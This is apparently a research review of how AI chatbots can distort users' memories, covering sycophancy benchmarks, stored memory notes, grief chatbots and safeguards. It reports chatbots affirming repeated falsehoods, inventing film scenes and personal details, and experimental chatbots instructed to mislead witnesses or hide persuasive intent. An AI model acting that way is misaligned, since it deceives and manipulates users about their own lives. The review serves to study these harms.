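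The blog post *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* claims that better-educated participants in this experiment were slightly more susceptible, perhaps because they engage more deeply with the chatbot, but it gives no figures. Education made no significant difference in the robbery experiment, and Deccan Herald reports that it didn't seem to matter in the experiment with edited photographs either. So there is no good evidence that education makes people more or less vulnerable.

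In the photograph experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked about similar traits, having people rate their familiarity with AI filters, their memory problems and their agreement with statements such as "The official media provides false information". Deccan Herald reports that younger people were somewhat more susceptible. In research on human misinformation, by contrast, people over 65 are more affected than younger adults. But participants in the photograph experiment were 38 on average, with a standard deviation of about 12, so probably only a few were over 65. The result may describe a difference between people in their twenties and people in their fifties, and it doesn't show how old age affects susceptibility.

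### Scepticism and persuasion

Studies of persuasion, rather than false memory, also suggest that being wary does not keep users safe from AI influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. Most were sceptical of the summaries, ranked them below the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants' rankings indicated. Some participants were swayed by summaries they had marked as unhelpful.

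The study's explanation is that people don't notice when a summary has already shaped their judgement, so making them more sceptical may not help. Something similar could happen with memory, but a shopper can follow a summary and still remember accurately what the reviews said. The finding is a reason to test sceptical people in a memory experiment, but it doesn't show whether scepticism protects against false memories.

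### Traits that nobody seems to have tested

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether loneliness, heavy reliance on AI, cognitive impairment or proneness to psychosis predicts memory distortion by AI. There are reasons to study each, although those reasons concern different risks.

Lonely people may use chatbots more, and heavier use may expose people to more false statements, even if each statement is no more likely to mislead them than to mislead anyone else. An experiment that gives everyone the same five false details would miss this difference in exposure. To measure that difference, researchers would have to record how much people use chatbots in daily life and how often the replies are wrong.

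Cognitive impairment could increase susceptibility, because people who have trouble working out where a detail came from should find it harder to separate a chatbot's account from their own experience. A study of proneness to psychosis would have to distinguish false memories from false beliefs. For example, a user convinced that a chatbot is sending secret messages has a false belief but doesn't necessarily remember anything that never happened.

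The existing experiments are poorly suited to finding vulnerable groups, because they recruited online volunteers and screened them. In the robbery experiment, 39 people failed the attention checks, and the researchers recruited others until they had 200 complete responses. Such checks keep out careless answers, but they also remove people who struggle to concentrate, who may be among the easiest to mislead.

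### What a usable predictor would need

The robbery regression has 17 coefficients, but none is for a suggestibility score. A better study would give participants a validated scale, such as Gudjonsson's, several days before the film so that the two sessions don't influence each other. Gudjonsson's Yield score, which measures the tendency to accept leading questions, should predict errors whether the questions come from a form or a chatbot. His Shift score, which measures the tendency to change answers after criticism, should matter more with the generative chatbot, because only that chatbot told people that their answers didn't fit the evidence.

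The study would also need more people, more false details or both. The table assumes a true correlation of 0.3 between the trait and suggestibility, an 80% chance of detecting it, and false details as consistent as those Zhu and colleagues used. The last column is for showing that the trait matters more with a chatbot than in a comparison group where it has no link with errors.

| False details in the test | People needed to detect the link in one misled group | People needed per group to show that the link differs |
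|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 1,490 |
| 5 | 220 | 430 |
| 24 | 110 | 220 |

Adding false details is probably easier than recruiting more people, since going from five details to 24 halves the number of people needed. But a chatbot that is wrong 24 times may make people suspicious. Spreading the details over two films, as Zhu and colleagues did with their slideshows, would help. The number of people needed would be somewhat higher than these estimates, since scales such as Gudjonsson's also have measurement error.

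Finally, the predictor should work in a second task with new people. Errors in different memory tasks barely correlate, so a score that predicts who will misremember a filmed robbery may be useless for a conversation about the user's childhood. Researchers should finalize the scoring formula before collecting the second dataset, because a formula fitted to many traits in one sample almost always does worse in the next.

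## What deployed chatbots do and what case reports show

Unlike the chatbots in the experiments, ordinary chatbots have no instructions to mislead users, but they could still distort memory by agreeing with whatever users say about the past. Many also store notes about their users, which can carry a mistake from one conversation into the next.

### How a guess could become a stored fact

Suppose a man tells a chatbot about a car accident his family had when he was small. He thinks his uncle was driving, but it might have been his father. His guess could harden in four steps:

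1. He mentions his uncle and says he isn't sure.
2. The chatbot accepts the uncle and adds to the story, perhaps by saying how frightening it must have been to see him lose control of the car.
3. The system saves a note that the user was in an accident as a child and that his uncle was driving.
4. Months later he asks why he hates being a passenger, and the chatbot brings up the accident with his uncle.

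By then he may have forgotten that the uncle was his own guess, and he may take the reply as independent confirmation. The second step resembles the confirmatory feedback in the robbery experiment, and the fourth repeats the detail after a delay.

No published study appears to have followed one recollection through all four steps, but researchers have tested models on each of the last three. These tests measure how often a chatbot makes or supports a false suggestion. They can't show how often a memory changes as a result, because they don't test anyone's memory.

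### Repeating a false claim fifty times

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested how seven models respond to a user who keeps repeating a false claim. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*. The researchers wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and sent each one to a model 50 times in a single conversation, including the full conversation history each time. Annotators who didn't know which model had written a response judged whether it affirmed the falsehood.

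ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed the statements in 12.3% of its 5,000 responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%, or four responses. The other four models stayed below 1.5%. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed three of the 100 statements the first time it was asked and 18 the fiftieth time. It switched back and forth on some statements, so the last answer a user got depended partly on when they stopped asking.

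In a second experiment, the researchers argued with the models across 33 prompts that ranged from mild disagreement to insults. DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods on 22.2% of turns, according to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026). That figure is doubtful because the model often replied with sarcasm and the annotators agreed less about its answers than about any other model's.

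The researchers also showed the models their own wrong answers in a new conversation. Four models corrected every one, which suggests that pressure from the earlier conversation, rather than a lack of knowledge, had caused many of the errors. A chatbot with stored memory, however, may carry the effects of an earlier conversation into a new one.

These rates are a poor guide to what happens with personal memories. A model has learned from a lot of text that cheese isn't green, but it has no independent information about who was driving in a family's car accident. Even among public facts, the models did worse with obscure ones, which made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations. The models therefore affirmed obscure statements about 1.4 times as often as the others, and a family's car accident is more obscure than anything on the list. However, the rates may be too high for ordinary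 use today, because hardly anyone repeats a claim 50 times and all seven models are now old.

It can be reasonable for a chatbot to accept what users say about their own lives. If a user mentions an accident, for example, the chatbot has no reason to doubt that it happened. The chatbot makes a mistake when it treats "I think it was my uncle" as certain or adds its own details, and a test that uses false statements about cheese can't detect that.

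### Asking about a scene that doesn't exist

*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested how chatbots respond when a user misremembers a film. For each of 1,000 popular films, the researchers chatted with a model about the model's favourite character and scene in it. They then asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" If necessary, they added that they meant an explicit reference. The table shows how often seven of the 12 models agreed that the film had such a scene.

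| Model | After the first question | After either question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.6% | 55.2% |
| Grok 4 | 34.1% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 58.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.6% | 78.6% |
| Average of all 12 | 40.9% | 53.3% |

The researchers estimate that 11.6% of the films actually mention Hitler. Even if the models had confirmed all of those, the average model would still have invented a scene for at least 29% of the films after the first question. The newer GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o.

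If the estimate of how many real references exist is right, Claude Opus 4 at first failed to confirm at least a third of them and Claude Sonnet 4 at least half. Their resistance to false claims may come partly from a general tendency not to confirm unusual claims. A chatbot with this tendency would plant fewer false memories, but it might make users doubt some true ones.

Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why the models invented scenes. In another part of the study, the models wrote true and false statements about the films and later had to say which were which. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged 94% of its own statements when it gave a definite answer. The researchers then mentioned the false statements casually in conversation, using openings such as "For me, I really love the scene where", as quoted in The Laconia Daily Sun. Gemini and DeepSeek went along with the falsehoods nearly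 half the time, according to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*.

Users can also ask chatbots leading questions, and the model then has to detect the false detail. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested models on political questions that contained a false assumption. A GPT model accepted the assumption in 41.4% of its answers, a LLaMA model in 31.3% and a Mistral model in 64.1%. Although LLaMA accepted the assumption less often than GPT, it also clearly rejected it less often (20.7% of answers, compared with 38.1%), and nearly half of its answers were too vague to do either.

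The models in the film study also invented details. When the researchers asked about *Good Will Hunting*, which has no such scene, GPT made up a plausible one. RIT notes that models often included accurate historical facts about Hitler in their invented scenes. These details would give a user who only half remembered the film something to picture. The user could check by watching the film again, which isn't possible with a childhood memory.

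### What the systems store

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the notes that ChatGPT had saved about real people. Eighty regular users obtained their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them to researchers. The histories contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the 80 users.

Only 4% of the memories ChatGPT saved followed a request to save, change or delete something. It saved the rest without being asked, although the researchers found requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store" and could have missed some. Just over half of the memories contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure. Users can view and delete saved memories, but they have no reason to check one they don't know exists.

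Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the memories came directly from what the user had said, and they take this as a sign that the system represents conversations faithfully. This is less reassuring for false memories, because a faithful note of a mistaken recollection preserves the mistake. A note can also match what a user said about his uncle but omit that he wasn't sure.

Stored notes can also leave out doubts the chatbot expressed. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a simulated user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a model a related question in a new session, giving it either the full earlier conversation or only the notes taken by one of three commercial memory products. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from an answer it had got right without any context to the one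 that fitted the user's misconception.

| What the model had from the earlier conversation | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes by Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes by MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes by Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the way these products take notes. They tend to record short statements of what the user believes and leave out the assistant's corrections. In a variation on the moral dilemmas, Mem0's notes led to sycophantic answers almost as often when the assistant had objected to the user (42.1%) as when it had supported them (43.7%). If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. In the accident example, a chatbot that asked "Could it have been your father?" might therefore have little effect on the note unless the man changed his story.

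The large effects were all on moral questions, where it may be reasonable for a model to give some weight to a user's values, although the researchers chose dilemmas on which most people agree. GPT-5.2 rarely changed its answers to science questions, which it could answer without the note. Personal recollections differ from both because the note may be the only information the model has about them.

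Other models do worse on factual questions. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), adding a misleading memory about the user raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of sycophantic answers from 24.3% to 52.3%, the largest increase among three models. *PersistBench* (2026) also describes models that defer to a user because a stored note says the user is an expert, so a memory can encourage sycophancy without stating a wrong fact.

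All of these tests used artificial users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, instead had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a memory profile drawn from a student's chats, and measured how often the advice found no fault with the person asking. The profiles increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. However, the study measured flattering advice, which a model could give without accepting a false account of the conflict.

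### When a user asks the chatbot to remember

People treat chatbots as a record of their lives. *MemUse* (2026) collected 72 moments from the conversations of people who kept a diary with an AI system. In one, a woman asked, "Remember when I told you I got a lot of lemons?" She had told it earlier that a friend gave her lemons when her family had the flu. The risk of false memories arises when the user's version is wrong.

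Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this in *OP-Bench*. They took long conversation histories, invented plausible but false variants of their contents, and wrote 200 questions that referred to these variants as if they were real. The correct reply was that the model had no record of the invented detail. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (complete agreement with the false memory) to 100 (complete resistance).

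| Model | Without stored memories | With one of four memory systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5 | 22.2 to 26.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.8 | 16.7 to 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 18.5 to 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4 | 14.0 to 17.1 |

Stored memories made every model less resistant, even though the system could search them and find no match. The false variants resembled real entries, so the systems may have retrieved the real entry and the model may have mistaken it for a match. Hu and colleagues also found that models gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much weight as the user's question, even after adjusting for length.

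These scores are not percentages of users misled or of answers given, and models may behave differently in an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that models behaved very differently in the chat interface than in automated tests, which usually bypass it. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, but even updated models still reinforced them substantially.

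### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Some people use chatbots to talk to a simulation of someone who has died. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had done this for at least a month, most of them with a simulated parent or grandparent. Users describe the person to the chatbot, and some add recordings of the person's voice.

One woman showed an old photograph to a chatbot playing her grandmother. It replied that the day had been very windy and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf, wrapping it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman had no memory of this and began to wonder whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up.

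The chatbot's reply combined several techniques from the implantation studies, although nobody had instructed it to mislead her. It described a specific scene, linked it to a real photograph and gave her something to picture. It also spoke as a relative who had been there, the kind of source that participants in the mall studies trusted.

Li and Lan present this exchange as an example of how invented memories blur with real ones. But the woman was still trying to work out where the detail of the scarf came from. She had correctly identified the chatbot as a possible source and didn't come to remember the scarf itself. The interview shows that an ordinary chatbot can make someone doubt their memory. Researchers would have to ask her about the photograph again months later to find out whether the doubt turned into a memory.

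Other interviewees described changes in emphasis. One said that conversations with her simulated grandmother had deepened memories that used to be vague. Another said she would gradually forget her father's stern side, because she didn't want him to become like that. Users choose what to tell the chatbot, which repeats it to them, so they rehearse pleasant memories more than painful ones. This could distort someone's picture of a parent without adding any false events.

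Users' memories could also lead them to question what the chatbot said. One woman told her simulated father that he had never talked to her that way. Mistakes by the chatbot reminded some users that they were talking to a machine.

Li and Lan did not compare these accounts with family records or relatives' memories, so a memory that felt clearer may or may not have been more accurate. Their interview guide also included somewhat leading questions about whether the AI had "subtly influenced your actual memories" and whether user and AI were "creating new memories and stories together". Every participant had used the chatbot for at least a month, so the study probably missed people who tried it once and disliked it.

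Seventeen of the 26 used Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese chatbot. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), Doubao's overall share of correct answers barely changed when users stated a wrong belief, as long as its reasoning mode was on. But a chatbot that plays a dead grandmother has to make things up to stay in character, so it can resist false claims about public facts and still invent personal details, such as a scarf.

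### People who edit their own photographs

People can also change the record of their past without any suggestion from a chatbot. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) asked 12 adults in Australia to bring photographs from about one, five and ten years earlier and edit them with an AI tool. Among other things, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to change a photograph to match their memory better.

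Participants cared more about how the moment had felt than about accuracy. They considered edits that affected a person's identity, especially the face, unacceptable, but freely changed the surroundings. Yet changes to the surroundings had the largest relative effect in the experiment with edited photographs, so edits people consider harmless may be among the riskier ones.

That comparison has a weakness, because other people had made the edits in the experiment. Someone who asks for a sunnier sky may remember asking, but they may also forget, as people in *The AI Memory Gap* forgot which ideas had come from an AI. If they forget, a photograph edited to match an inaccurate memory would later seem to confirm it. Wu and colleagues raise the possibility that edits shift recollection, but they studied the experience of editing, not the accuracy of later memories.

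### Delusions that people develop with a chatbot

The best-known cases of harm from agreeable chatbots concern beliefs. Jain and colleagues mention a man who talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours and became convinced he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* proposes a "delusional feedback loop" between users and chatbots, based on a review of research and case material.

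The philosopher Lucy Osler connects such cases with memory in *Hallucinating with AI* (2026). She starts from the theory of distributed cognition, according to which people do some of their thinking and remembering with tools such as notebooks. If someone routinely uses a chatbot to remember events and tell their life story, an error by the chatbot becomes an error in that shared process. The error can also start with the user. Unlike a notebook, a chatbot can agree with a false account and build on it, and it seems like another person who shares the user's view. Osler argues that people can hallucinate with an AI in this way and end up with distorted memories as well as delusions.

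One of her examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021. He had told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin, and it had replied with admiration. The exchange supports her point that a chatbot can sustain a delusion the user brought to it. It is weaker evidence for the claim about memory, because the conversation was about who Chail thought he was and what he planned to do, not an event he misremembered.

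Her argument also raises the question of what counts as a false memory. If a chatbot's notes are part of a person's memory, a false note might count as a distorted memory before the person recollects anything. Psychologists would normally call it a false memory only once the person remembered the event, and with good reason, since otherwise a wrong date in a paper diary would be a false memory too. But the wider definition draws attention to people who stop trying to remember and ask the chatbot instead.

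### Recovered memories and testimony

As of December 2026, no published case report appears to describe someone who came to remember childhood abuse through conversations with a chatbot, or a witness whose testimony changed because they prepared it with one. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such cases don't exist, because a therapist or lawyer may never ask whether someone discussed a memory with a chatbot.

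A report of this kind would also be hard to interpret. Someone might start to remember abuse while using a chatbot because it suggested that abuse had happened, because it gave them a private place to think about something that had really happened, or because they had already begun to remember and wanted to talk about it. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need an account from before the conversations and independent evidence about the event.

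Cases with chatbots could be better documented than those of the 1990s, when there was often no recording of what a therapist had said. A saved chat shows who mentioned a detail first, how sure the user was at the time and what the chatbot added. If the man in the car accident ever had to testify, a lawyer could look up the conversation in which he said it might have been his father.

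## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Most advice on protecting memory from chatbots comes from research on human witnesses or on persuasion. The table sorts the main safeguards by where they apply and shows what researchers have tested them on.

| Where it applies | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The person | A warning that an account may contain errors | Tested on memory |
| The person | Recording one's own account first | Tested on memory |
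| The person | Learning how false memories arise | Tested on memory |
| The model | Not confirming unverified answers | Tested on memory |
| The model | Open questions | Tested on memory, but with chatbots only in neutral interviews |
| The model | Not inventing details, and stating uncertainty | Only proposed |
| The product | AI labels | Tested on memory and persuasion |
| The product | Disclosing the chatbot's purpose | Tested on persuasion |
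| The product | Showing the original record first | Tested on shopping decisions |
| The product | Storing summaries instead of separate facts | Tested on models' answers |
| The product | Logging the user's first account separately | Only proposed |
| Institutions | Laws on police reports and manipulation | In force, but apparently untested on memory |

### Warnings before and after

The best-tested safeguard is a warning that an account may be wrong. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 papers in which people received a warning after the misinformation, just before the memory test. It concluded that such warnings cut the misinformation effect to 43% of its usual size.

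Misinformation divided the odds of a correct answer by 3.40 on average without a warning, and by 1.47 with one. Blank and Launay got 43% by dividing 1.47 by 3.40, but this understates the benefit of a warning because an odds ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect. Suppose 80% of people who met no misinformation answer correctly, which gives odds of 4 to 1. After misinformation, 54% would answer correctly without a warning and 73% with one. The warning would shrink the loss from 26 percentage points to 7, about a quarter of its original size.

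Warnings that named the false detail did not work reliably better than warnings that only said the account might contain errors. This is encouraging for chatbots, because a developer can rarely tell users in advance which statements will be false. Warnings did work better when researchers explained why they had planted the errors, but the evidence comes from only three papers, and errors outside a laboratory are usually not planted, so this explanation would not apply.

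Warnings may help real witnesses less than these averages suggest. After a warning, people who recalled details in their own words still reported more misinformation than people who chose from given answers, and witnesses usually speak in their own words. Blank and Launay caution that the difference could be due to chance, because they tested many such differences.

A much larger analysis, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, covers 480 studies with 59,079 participants and also finds that warning people after they encounter misinformation reduces its effect. Warning them beforehand can work too. In an experiment described in Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020), people heard a misleading account of a crime and were warned before it, after it or not at all. The timing of the warning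 made little difference, according to a Neuroscience News article with the same title.

A warning about misleading information may not help someone who has already given a statement unless it comes soon after that information. Wulff, Karanian and colleagues, in *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors* (2025), showed people a film of a burglary. A day later, some took a memory test, and then everyone heard a misleading recap. Among those who had taken the early test, a warning straight after the recap raised accuracy on the details it had misstated from 23% to 36%. In a second experiment, the warning and the final test came a day after the recap, and the warning did not help.

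The delayed test alone probably doesn't explain this failure. Wulff and colleagues cite another study in which a warning given promptly still worked on a test 48 hours later. A chatbot that discusses a crime with a witness should therefore give its warning in the same conversation rather than in an email the next day.

### Recording one's own account first

In *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility* (2009), Chan, Thomas and Bulevich reported that recalling an event made people more susceptible to later misinformation about it, even though recall strengthens memory. (Jason Chan is not the Samantha Chan of the robbery experiment.) They showed 36 students an episode of the television series *24*. Half then answered 24 questions about it, such as what the terrorist had used to knock out a flight attendant, while the others played Tetris. Everyone later heard a recap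 in which eight of the details covered by the questions were false, for example a chloroform rag instead of a syringe.

On the final test, students who had answered the early questions reported the false version of those details about 20 percentage points more often. The result was similar for 60 older adults with an average age of about 73.

The early questions may have shown people which details to listen for. In a further experiment, 48 students reported everything they remembered for each question, whatever its source. Those who took the early test recalled 21 percentage points more misinformation than the others, but about as many correct details (54% versus 52%). They seem to have learned the false details better without losing the true ones. Chan, Thomas and Bulevich argue that early recall also makes the original memory easier to disrupt, but the similar rates of correct recall don't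 show this.

Asking people for a free account seems less risky than asking them specific questions, but it doesn't reliably protect them from misinformation. The Self-Administered Interview is a form that guides witnesses through a detailed account without an interviewer. *Protecting against misleading post-event information with a self-administered interview*, by Gabbert, Hope and colleagues, describes two studies of whether the form guards against misinformation, which other researchers have cited as evidence that early recall can help. But in *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview* (2024), a study of 141 people, neither the form nor an ordinary written account made participants less susceptible. *The effect of response modality on witness statements* compared spoken and typed versions. Both led to more detailed accounts a week later, but neither protected people from a misleading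 news report they had read in between.

The fifty-year analysis found no significant overall effect of early testing. Early testing may make little difference, or its harmful and protective effects may cancel out. Studies in this field vary so much that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one way of taking a statement.

Writing an account of an event before discussing it with a chatbot is still useful because the account preserves the original version for anyone to compare if the memory later changes. Dando and Adam found that an early statement to ChatCharlie improved recall a week later, but they didn't introduce misinformation in between.

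The account should also include how sure the person is. *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006) combined studies in which witnesses heard something like "Good, you identified the suspect". Such praise strongly inflated witnesses' later reports of how certain they had been and how good their view had been. If a chatbot praises a witness's answers before she records her confidence, the praise may inflate her rating.

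### Reversing a false memory

In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) tried to undo memories they had implanted. With help from parents, they suggested plausible childhood events, such as getting lost or having an accident, to 52 people (according to Inverse). Interviewers used only light suggestion with one group, but with the other they also used guided imagery, praised new details and pressed people to try harder. After three interviews, 27% of the first group and 56% of the second had false memories, according to Greene and colleagues.

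The researchers then gave two reminders, each followed by another interview. They first explained that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story, and then that people can come to remember things that never happened. False memories fell to about 15% and 25%, roughly the rates at the first interview. True memories changed less. A year later, after the researchers had revealed the deception, the rate was 5%.

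Belief in the event lasted longer than recollection of it. Greene and colleagues found that about 60% of the heavily pressed group still accepted that the event had happened after both reminders. Since behaviour depends more on belief than on recollection, a method that removes the mental images but leaves the belief may not prevent much harm. Some of the people who still believed may have been right, because a parent can forget that a child once got lost.

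It is hard to know how much of the drop came from the reminders, because all participants seem to have received them and the interviewers stopped pressuring them at about the same time. Some false memories might have faded anyway.

*Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025) compared trained and untrained groups and found no benefit from training. Participants first reported which of 20 childhood events had happened to them. A week later, the researchers told 294 participants that they had confirmed five events, including one they had actually denied, such as losing their swimming trunks in a pool. The next day, some learned about false memories from a video and practised working out where details came from. The others learned about playing music and played Tetris. Afterwards, 25.5% of the trained group and 25.2% of the untrained group believed or remembered the false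 event.

Most of these people believed the false claim without forming a false memory. Seven in the trained group and four in the other had a false memory, too few to show whether training affects recollection. The result for belief is clearer. To explain it, Bücken and colleagues suggest that the false claim seemed to come from the participants' own earlier answers, so a reminder to be careful about what other people had told them may have seemed irrelevant. A chatbot with stored notes can create the same situation by saying "You told me in March that your uncle was driving."

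Training has done somewhat better against false details of a filmed event. Bücken and colleagues describe two experiments in which an educational video raised accuracy on details that participants had been misled about, from 59% to 64% in one and from 56% to 62% in the other. These gains are useful but small, given that participants had just learned that their memories might be wrong.

### Questions that don't suggest the answer

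Investigators already have guidance on questioning people without leading them. In 2021, experts working with Juan Méndez, a former UN special rapporteur on torture, published the Principles on Effective Interviewing, commonly called the Méndez Principles. The principles favour open questions that let a person give a free account, and caution against leading questions. They address human interviewers, but a developer could build the same approach into a chatbot.

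The table shows how a chatbot that asks leading questions and one that asks neutral questions might interview a hypothetical witness to the robbery from the chatbot experiment. In that robbery, the robbers arrived on foot.

| Point in the interview | Leading chatbot | Neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Was there a camera where the robbers left the car? | Please tell me everything you remember, from start to finish. It's fine to say you don't know. |
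| She mentions a camera | Correct. It probably filmed the car too. | Thank you. What else do you remember about that area? |
| She isn't sure how the robbers arrived | The records show a car, though few people noticed it. | That's fine. When did you first see them? |
| She asks whether she is right | Yes, other witnesses said the same. | I can't confirm that. I only need what you remember. |
| Closing | So they drove up, and a camera filmed them. | Here is your account in your own words. Would you change anything? Did you hear or read any of it elsewhere? |

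The neutral chatbot never mentions a car, because the witness hasn't. It also doesn't confirm her correct answers, because she could then take its silence about other answers as a sign that she was wrong. The question about sources comes after her account, so it prompts her to check where each detail came from without interrupting her.

Of these changes, leaving out confirmation has the most direct support, from the comparison of the two chatbots in the robbery experiment and from the studies of praise for eyewitnesses. Nobody appears to have tested the whole neutral script against the leading one.

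Open questions alone aren't enough, because they can contain a false premise. "Tell me about the time you got lost in the shop" is open, but it treats the event as real. The interviewers in the Irish mall study asked open questions about an event like this. When a chatbot discusses a user's childhood, the premise and any doubts about it have to come from the user. If a man thinks his uncle was driving but isn't sure, the chatbot should say "You weren't sure who was driving" and add no details.

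Developers also need to read a sample of the transcripts to check that a chatbot follows its instructions, since ChatGPT was told to ask children open questions and mostly did not.

### What developers' published rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents on how the companies want their models to behave. Both companies oppose sycophancy and rule out manipulating users. Under the Model Spec, a model shouldn't change its position just to agree with a user. Anthropic wants Claude to express no more or less confidence than it has, and to influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument.

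These rules cover much of what the police chatbot did in the robbery experiment, such as citing records that didn't exist. But neither document appears to specifically address suggesting events from a user's own past. A model could follow the general rules and still say "It must have been frightening to see him lose control of the car", which is sympathetic and not obviously false, though the user never described seeing it.

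Role play leaves a bigger gap. Anthropic's honesty rules cover sincere statements but not roles the user has asked for, and OpenAI also allows role play. This makes sense for fiction, but when a chatbot plays a user's grandmother and invents details such as a windy day and a scarf, it stays in role while making a false claim about the user's life.

Models don't always follow such rules either, as GPT-5's invented film scenes show. Only tests can show how close models come to the aims a company sets out in its rules, and very few such tests use personal memories.

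### Why labels and general scepticism may not help

The most common warning on a chatbot just identifies it as AI. In the accident-summary experiment, people who knew that an AI had written the summary did no better than those who thought a person had.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether two kinds of disclosure affect persuasion. They had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

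| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

People learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. Almost everyone in the label group remembered seeing it. The instructions, by contrast, gave people a reason to argue back.

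It isn't clear how to use this result to protect memory. A witness who learned that a police chatbot had instructions to support certain details might well resist those details, and an experiment could easily test this. But an ordinary chatbot that adds a false detail to someone's story has no hidden purpose to disclose.

A warning about how the chatbot tends to behave is closer to what ordinary users need. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people used a chatbot to discuss a real conflict, and the chatbot always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship.

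This is weaker evidence that the labels don't work than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat a label as ineffective only if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's sense of being in the right, the 95% ranges for the two sycophancy warnings include benefits of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so the warnings may have a small benefit, though one too small to rely on.

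One likely reason warnings work in memory experiments, while these labels do so little, is that the warnings prompt people to separate what they saw from what they read. Wulff and colleagues told people that nobody had checked the recap and that they should answer only from what they had seen in the film. A banner about AI gives no such instruction, and users see it during the chat, not when they later recall the event. A better label might appear when a user saves or signs a statement, and prompt them to identify which details came from the chatbot.

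General scepticism also doesn't distinguish true details from false ones. Bücken and colleagues describe an experiment in which a warning made people who had received no misinformation doubt accurate memories, so they gave fewer correct answers. Researchers call this the tainted truth effect. Blank and Launay found almost no such effect on average, so it isn't a reason to avoid warnings. But a chatbot is usually right, and a user who distrusts everything it says will reject many true statements to avoid a few false ones.

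### Keeping the original record

A user who can check the original doesn't have to decide how far to trust the chatbot's version. Which one the user sees first may matter. In *First Impressions*, 278 people judged products from AI summaries and customer reviews, and whichever they saw first tended to anchor their opinion. Summaries had more influence when seen first, while reviews had about the same influence in either position and could replace an opinion formed from a summary.

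If memory works similarly, an app should show a photograph or transcript before its description, and a police officer should watch the footage before reading the AI's draft. This is very uncertain, because the shoppers had no memory of the products to distort. A link to the original also protects only people who open it.

In a conversation, the original record is what the user first said. Bensal and colleagues tested two ways to stop stored notes from making a model sycophantic. The first added an instruction that the notes might contain opinions or misconceptions. The second replaced the separate notes with a summary of the whole conversation, which was about as short but could keep the assistant's objections next to the user's claim. The summary worked better. Both tests measured the model's answers, so they don't show whether users' memories would benefit.

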